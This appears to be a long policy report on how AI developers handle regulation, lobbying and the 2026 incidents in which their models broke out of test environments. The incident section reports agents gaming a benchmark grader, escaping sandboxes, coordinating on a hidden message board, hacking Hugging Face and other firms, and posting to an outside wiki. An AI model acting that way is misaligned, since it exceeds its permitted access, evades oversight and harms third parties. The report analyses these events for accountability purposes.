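xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 over a state law that requires developers of generative AI to reveal what data they trained on. The law took effect days later. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and asked the court to block it. The company argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public.

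xAI's lawsuit counts as defiance because the company openly contested the demand, though suing is a lawful way to do that. The suit doesn't show whether xAI obeyed the law in the meantime, since a company can publish the required information while trying to have the requirement struck down.

xAI's two answers fit together. It accepted the safety chapter of the EU Code and rejected the copyright chapter, and then it challenged a law about training data. Oliver's predictors suggested that resistance would vary more by duty than by company. xAI's behaviour fits this, though an equally simple explanation is that promising to manage catastrophic risk costs less than revealing what a model learned from.

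Anthropic complied on 12 June 2026 when the US Commerce Department used export controls to order it to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

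Both acts count as acquiescence and fit Oliver's prediction that stronger coercion produces less resistance. They are weak evidence of either company's commitment to safety, because a company facing an export-control order has few other options. The kind of demand also mattered, because Anthropic could not have withdrawn its models only on paper without customers noticing at once. A company can much more easily comply only on paper when SB 53 requires a framework.

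### Enforcement in 2026

After the summer's incidents, regulators and campaigners turned mostly to older laws.

| Action | Legal basis | What it seeks | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Consumer protection law | Documents and testimony | Investigation continues |
| European Commission inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | EU AI Act | Information, with fines possible later | Formal investigations planned for December or January |
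| Private suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack | California's computer-crime law | An order to prevent further hacking | Filed 29 September |
| Advocacy groups' suit against five developers | California's Unfair Competition Law | A halt to further development | Filed 12 November |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law | An injunction, repayment of gains and fines | Filed 16 November |

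By mid-October, the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Neither company's statement shows how much the company has handed over.

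The European inquiry could lead to the largest stated fine, up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. A developer with sales of $20 billion could owe $600 million, 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the inquiry the first test of the Act's enforcement. The Commission says it has only requested information so far and is still assessing the replies.

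OpenAI called the September suit over the Hugging Face attack "completely without merit". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on a California law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. If the court applies that law, the argument will be about what OpenAI did and knew.

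SB 53 plays a limited role in these cases because only the attorney general can seek its penalties. Private plaintiffs need another way to sue, such as the Unfair Competition Law, which generally lets them challenge business practices that break a different statute. Four advocacy groups used that law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to halt further development, which goes far beyond anything SB 53 requires.

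California Attorney General Bonta also relied on older law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute on its title page. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and failed to follow its own internal policies. These claims don't depend on 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Fines are $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The total will depend on how the court counts violations.

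The complaint also describes OpenAI's response to the state's investigation. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September. He says it sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to detail every incident it knew about, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer faces, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

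That reply is about fairness between companies and doesn't answer the charge of withholding documents. OpenAI's response to the subpoena was compromise if it openly gave the state only part of what it asked for, and avoidance if it presented a partial answer as complete. So far the public has heard mainly the attorney general's side, and companies often negotiate the scope of a subpoena for legitimate reasons. A court could order OpenAI to produce the internal records, which would show much more about its testing than SB 53 has made public.

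## How do companies try to shape the rules?

The companies now under investigation also helped to write, amend or defeat many of the rules they face. Oliver calls this manipulation, a term that covers co-opting critics, influencing a rule and controlling the body that sets it. The term does not imply dishonesty. To judge whether the public gains or loses, we have to look at what the company asked for.

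### How influence works

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. They included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

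| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer debate towards certain problems, or offer their own policies as the default |
| Advocacy | 13 | Hold private meetings, dinners and panels, and work through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research and supply computing power, which affects what academics study |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold details of models and data, and share flattering examples |
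| Status | 7 | Rely on the technical and social standing of their executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Shape press coverage |

The counts show how many interviews included someone who identified a channel as important. They don't measure how well the channel works, and the list probably prompted some answers.

Companies' safety frameworks can also set the agenda for regulation. Experts worried that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments were doing this. SB 53, which came later, is consistent with this concern because it requires large developers to publish a kind of document that developers invented. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A former congressional staffer, however, suggested that a large company may want its existing practices made law so that it spends little more on compliance while its competitors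 have to catch up.

The study defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Most interviewees did not think this had happened to American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would secure weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. In early 2024, no interviewee thought companies were trying to shape the institutions that would regulate them, but by September 2026, three companies were designing such an institution.

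Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more critical in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They looked for signs of influence in news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The summary compares the techniques with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage can show which tactics companies use, but it doesn't reliably show how often private lobbying succeeds.

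### Using safety to argue against regulation

A company can also use its safety work as a reason to regulate it less. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a circular argument about evaluations, the tests that decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards:

1. Companies adopt voluntary frameworks that rely on evaluations, which they present as rigorous.
2. They tell lawmakers that the science of evaluation is too young for detailed rules.
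3. Companies and governments fund more research on evaluation.
4. The research makes evaluations look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for relying on the voluntary frameworks.

In its response to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, Anthropic called the field's youth "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point in a submission the year before. Yew and Judge argue that even a useful safety measure, such as testing, can help a company avoid binding rules.

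The first two steps are compatible. A rough test may give a developer enough reason to be careful but still be too rough to write into a statute, where it could stay in force after it stops being useful. This is a reason to oppose prescribing particular tests, but not to oppose disclosure, access for outsiders or penalties for false statements, none of which need a mature science. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which has rules of this kind but prescribes no tests, so the company acted consistently with the reason it gave.

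Companies have also asked for open-source exceptions. Google asked the EU to state clearly that open-source software fell outside the AI Act, and the final law contains a partial exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Open models help outside researchers, but an exception would also have benefited Meta, which called its Llama models open-source, a description others disputed.

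Businesses cite relatively few sources when they comment on possible AI rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 possible federal rules and requests for information on AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited more than twice as many. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, which suggests that firms leave the formal arguments to their associations.

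Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little evidence that companies capture regulators through information. They counted citations rather than changes to the final rules, and their business category covers far more than frontier developers. They also couldn't observe the private meetings that Wei's interviewees described. Still, the study shows that businesses often ask for evidence-based policy while including relatively little evidence in their written comments.

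### Different positions on the same bills

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a safety protocol, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. Meanwhile, Congress was considering pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Pre-emption, 2025 |
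|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asks for amendments, then says the benefits probably outweigh the costs | Endorses it | Opposes a ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| OpenAI | Opposes it and prefers federal rules | Asks California to accept other commitments as compliance | Asks for it, alongside voluntary cooperation with the federal government |
| Google | Opposes it | Does not endorse it | Asks for it |
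| Meta | Opposes it | Calls it a positive step once it is law | Lobbies for the ten-year ban |

In July 2024 Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove from SB 1047 a planned state agency and the power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers accepted several of its requests, and in August Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic may have made the bill more workable, or weakened it and then given it only lukewarm support. Its critics can fairly point out that penalties before harm are the most likely to prevent a catastrophe.

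The rest of the industry was mostly hostile. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes large parts of it fighting even this narrow bill as hard as they could. Elon Musk was an exception, saying that California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI was then a newcomer trying to catch up, so his support doesn't fit the theory that only established companies want such laws.

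In August 2025 OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies duplicate work, but it would also have let them satisfy California's law just by signing. Signing the Code did not prevent the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic a year later.

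OpenAI's statements have also varied by audience and over time. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI may favour one kind of licence and oppose another, or it may have changed its mind, but Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

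### What the federal bills would override

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ten-year ban from a budget bill. Amodei had called the ban too blunt an instrument. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the idea returned in June 2026 in a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

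In July lawmakers took the part on frontier developers and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill included independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depended on the developer's size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

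The revised FRONTIER Act is quite different from the July bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. A company that says it supports the FRONTIER Act should therefore say which version it means. A company that backed the July bill because it wanted audits has little reason to abandon the new one, but a company that mainly wanted relief from state laws will probably withdraw its support.

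### Election money

Federal lobbying by the newer developers was fairly small until recently. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. Meta spent more than $24 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Companies and their leaders have since put much larger sums into elections:

- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political committee that raised $125 million in 2025. It favours a single national framework and has campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.
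- Meta had committed $65 million to its own political committees by February 2026, mainly for state elections, according to the *New York Times*.
- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds Leading the Future, promised to support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Large donations can therefore influence legislators before a committee spends anything against them.

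Brockman gave his own money, so the donation doesn't establish OpenAI's position. But he has also joined Altman in calling for limits on AI, and that call would be more credible if he funded candidates who would enact them. Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public statements, though a company that expected to meet strict rules more easily than its rivals might also make such a donation. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, so his spending is weak evidence of his views on AI rules. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what donors spent in the 2026 midterms.

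### A standards body without a regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees but overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

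The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the authority plans to cover testing before release, incident reports and the certification of auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unknown. The companies have copied FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, but left out an equivalent of the SEC, the government agency that oversees FINRA and can overrule it.

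Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally sought a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李佳 (Li Jia), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. If Li's account is right, Zuckerberg helped to stop a federally overseen body and then circulated the draft of the voluntary Joint Commitment.

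The new body could also co-opt critics. Li reports that the founders have discussed Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, as a possible scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. Her advice could make the standards much better, but it would also make it harder for METR to criticise them as an outsider, even if nobody intended that.

The founders do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers, but the authority would set the thresholds that could bring them in later. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such a body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries by founding an institution.

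*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for private governance under government oversight. It warns that industry could also capture a central government regulator, even without corruption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that developers should contribute their expertise but not write the rules that bind them. The paper and ARI disagree about how much to trust the state, but the planned authority meets neither of their standards because no public body has the final say.

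### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

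Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If p is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If a better model raises p to one in five every time, the perplexity falls to 5. The measure is attractive because it takes little computation and falls fairly smoothly as models improve.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models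 became more dangerous.

Kaplan's objection is strong, but a company can also delay a rule indefinitely by finding fault with every measure. Because Anthropic published its figures, its objection is less likely to be a delaying tactic. Proposing a better measure and accepting a limit based on it would be even more convincing.

The limit would hold back whichever company reached it first and give rivals time to catch up. But it could also protect the leading companies if no others could afford the safeguards needed to go further.

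### Do companies want to be bound, or protected?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was harming start-ups. Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that technical laws tend to favour large companies, because those companies gain more from shaping the laws than the public gains from monitoring them. He prefers general laws against fraud and harm. Regulators did use such laws in response to the incidents of 2026, but mostly after the harm had occurred.

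Anthropic responded to Sacks by pointing out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heaviest requirements. That is strong evidence against the claim that this law shuts out start-ups. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted to be bound by the law, because the company had already published a framework and SB 53 required few expensive changes.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, but competitors that agree to hold back a product can harm customers even if their motives are good.

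American courts generally protect companies from antitrust liability when they jointly ask the government for a law, so seeking a public rule is legally safer than making a private pact. Government supervision can also protect a private body, as in 1975, when the Supreme Court shielded the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them. The planned standards authority would have no such supervisor. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

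A company may sincerely want a rule that also hurts its rivals, so looking for a single motive is unlikely to settle the matter. Its requests and conduct are more informative:

| What to examine | Suggests it accepts being bound | Suggests it wants protection |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments it requests in private | They keep penalties and outside checks | They remove them, or exempt what the company already does |
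| Cost of the rule | The company must change its own practice | Mainly its rivals must change |
| Small developers | Duties rise with risk and size | Everyone pays the same high fixed cost |
| Its position before a launch | It still supports the rule when its own model is at stake | It asks for a delay or an exception |

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill now before Congress, could provide some of this evidence. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. It would also let the government's AI testing centre require limits on how fast capabilities grow, similar to those Altman and Brockman proposed but legally binding. Companies that endorsed the bill would face few immediate burdens, since most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. OpenAI and Anthropic would reveal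 more through the amendments they requested, especially to the power to block a release and to the rule making developers liable for their models' unintended actions.

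## How do companies answer incidents, critics and outside graders?

After an accident, a company has to respond within days, often before it knows what happened, whereas it can spend months preparing its position on a bill. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all faced this problem after models from each company broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The accidents were similar enough that we can compare the companies' responses.

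### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and could fetch software only through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give this sequence:

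- 12 May: during a training run, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Agents begin to use the service as a message board.
- Late May: agents get onto the internet by making Artifactory send requests for them. An OpenAI team notices some of this.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the message board and decide not to stop the test.
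- 4 to 8 July: the agents' activity crashes Artifactory. Staff rebuild it, which wipes the message board, and restart the tests. The agents build a new board.
- 10 to 12 July: agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials, exploit unknown flaws and take control of parts of the company's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face makes the attack public.
- 19 to 21 July: OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role.

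The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had an answer, but their reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so days of further hacking could not have improved their scores.

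### What the other companies found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, the earliest in April. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.

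Meta and Google had used the same testing firm, Irregular. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, by guessing passwords in one case and using exposed credentials in the others. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the story and that Irregular had notified the developers involved in late July.

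| | Speed | Detail | Fault | Corrective steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One day after linking its agents to the attack | Technical report after five weeks, with a separate outside review | Admits misalignment and missed warnings | Suspends some training; requires more monitoring |
| Anthropic | Six days after finding the first three incidents | Long reports and a full transcript | Blames mainly operations, then admits misalignment | Pauses some tests and training; sets rules for outside testers |
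| Google | About seven weeks after Irregular's notice | Short statement | Denies misalignment | Works with the tester on new procedures |
| Meta | Within about two weeks of Irregular's notice | Short statement | Calls the behaviour similar to other companies' incidents | Promises a "full retrospective" |

### Comparing the answers

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of willingness to report bad news, because Anthropic went looking for incidents, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing. However, Irregular also knew about the incidents, so the news might have come out anyway.

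Google had the same choice and kept quiet until a newspaper found out. It felt the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). No known law clearly required it, and Google made sure the three companies knew. Its seven weeks of public silence count as avoidance if the public expectation of disclosure is treated as a demand. Meta promised to publish a retrospective once it had all the facts, according to a quote in Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It appears not to have published one by early December, though it never set a date. Meta's statement was "very brief and vague", according to NPR's Huo in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected misconfigured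 test environments as an excuse and called for federal disclosure rules.

The companies differed most in what they admitted. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its training had rewarded some of the cheating behind it. It also admitted that it had not run its existing monitors on these tests, and that they would have caught the agents more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

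In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

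Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, and that Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google's denial is harder to accept because one of Anthropic's models had also stopped by itself, but usually kept attacking when researchers reran its transcript from earlier points. Google may be right about Gemini, but it has not published an analysis that would let outsiders check.

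OpenAI and Anthropic also changed how they work. At OpenAI, staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new practices for outside testers, such as keeping tests off the internet by default, writing the permitted targets into every prompt and monitoring runs as they happen. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until these practices were in place. It also paused some high-risk training for several weeks.

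### The warnings inside OpenAI

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report on ignored warnings at OpenAI. According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

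OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report. He added that OpenAI needed to improve faster. His reply, as summarised there, did not dispute the emails.

If the report is accurate, the executives received the warnings and answered them, so structural secrecy, in which warnings get lost on the way up, explains this failure poorly. It fits much better with a different failure in OpenAI's own account, in which one team saw the message board in late May but the leaders who handled the Artifactory outage in July did not know about it. One company can therefore have both problems, and better reporting channels would solve only the second.

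OpenAI also kept quiet about an incident that outsiders later discovered. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. It also notes that the incident did not clearly fall under the EU Code of Practice's reporting duties, which cover security breaches and serious harm.

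On 16 September OpenAI published reporting rules and six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Under the rules, as described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI will report simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and security or legal obligations can delay any report. Employees who think the company is wrongly withholding an incident can appeal to senior leaders. Senior leaders reportedly dismissed the earlier warnings, so this safeguard would be stronger if employees could appeal to someone outside management.

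### Four statements in nine hours

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four competing developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. At 10 a.m. Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must pace the most advanced models and warning that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and in an interview released that day he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said that the details needed working out.

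In Berkowitz's account, none of the four statements set a speed limit or a date. Amodei also argued that any slowdown should be limited, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the statements were a bid for regulatory capture.

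| Company | Acts after 12 September |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pauses its most advanced training for 11 days; holds back GPT-6.1 Astra; proposes limits on capability |
| Anthropic | Publishes figures on the proposed measure and offers to work with OpenAI on limits |
| Google | Plans a standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic; no pause publicly known |
| SpaceX | No pause publicly known |

All four also signed the Joint Commitment. By December there was still no agreed limit on how fast any of them could go.

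OpenAI did the most to slow down. It announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Chinese report, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (凤凰网, 2026). But an accident had prompted the training pause, and OpenAI had already suspended training in the summer, so it might have paused training and withheld the model even without the September statements. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's doubt that the industry could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A developer would give better evidence of pacing by delaying a model that had passed its tests, with no accident or regulator forcing the decision.

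Altman decided to keep OpenAI private, giving up a chance to raise money, although the company could still go public later. Anthropic went ahead with its share offering, which is compatible with pacing but gives the company more shareholders who may object to a delay.

### Exit agreements and subpoenas

OpenAI has handled individual critics less openly than it handled the Hugging Face attack. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that the company required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreements also forbade them to reveal this condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

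Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. He may not have read them closely, but the company could no longer present the provision as an isolated clause. Within days OpenAI removed the clause and told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, but not those with mutual agreements, which bound the company too.

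The withdrawal counts as acquiescence, and it let former staff speak without risking their equity. OpenAI also published its policy on reporting misconduct. The current version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers AI safety concerns and treats retaliation as misconduct.

The policy will matter most in disputes like the one in October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI had fired safety staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Their role in the investigation doesn't show that OpenAI fired them because of it. An independent review of OpenAI's reasons would be informative, since other staff will judge from this case whether they can safely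 report a problem.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. The subpoenas were part of its legal fight with Musk, who had sued to stop its restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that opposed it. Companies in lawsuits often subpoena third parties, and it would have been relevant to the case if a rival had been secretly paying for criticism.

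But the requests went beyond funding. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI asked for his private messages about SB 53, a bill then before the California legislature that had no obvious connection to Musk's suit. The Midas Project said OpenAI asked which journalists, officials and former employees it had spoken to about the restructuring. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

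Subpoenas can burden a small group even if it has nothing to hide, because it has to pay lawyers and reassure its sources. But that burden doesn't show that a company meant to silence its critics. The questions about Musk's funding served the lawsuit and don't need to be classified here. The request about SB 53 comes closer to what Oliver called "attack", because it targeted people promoting a rule.

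### How outside grading is meant to work

Outside graders put pressure on companies by affecting the companies' reputations. They choose indicators, collect evidence from published documents and questionnaires, and publish a ranking that staff, customers and regulators can use. This makes AI safer only if companies care about the ranking and can't improve their grade just by writing better documents.

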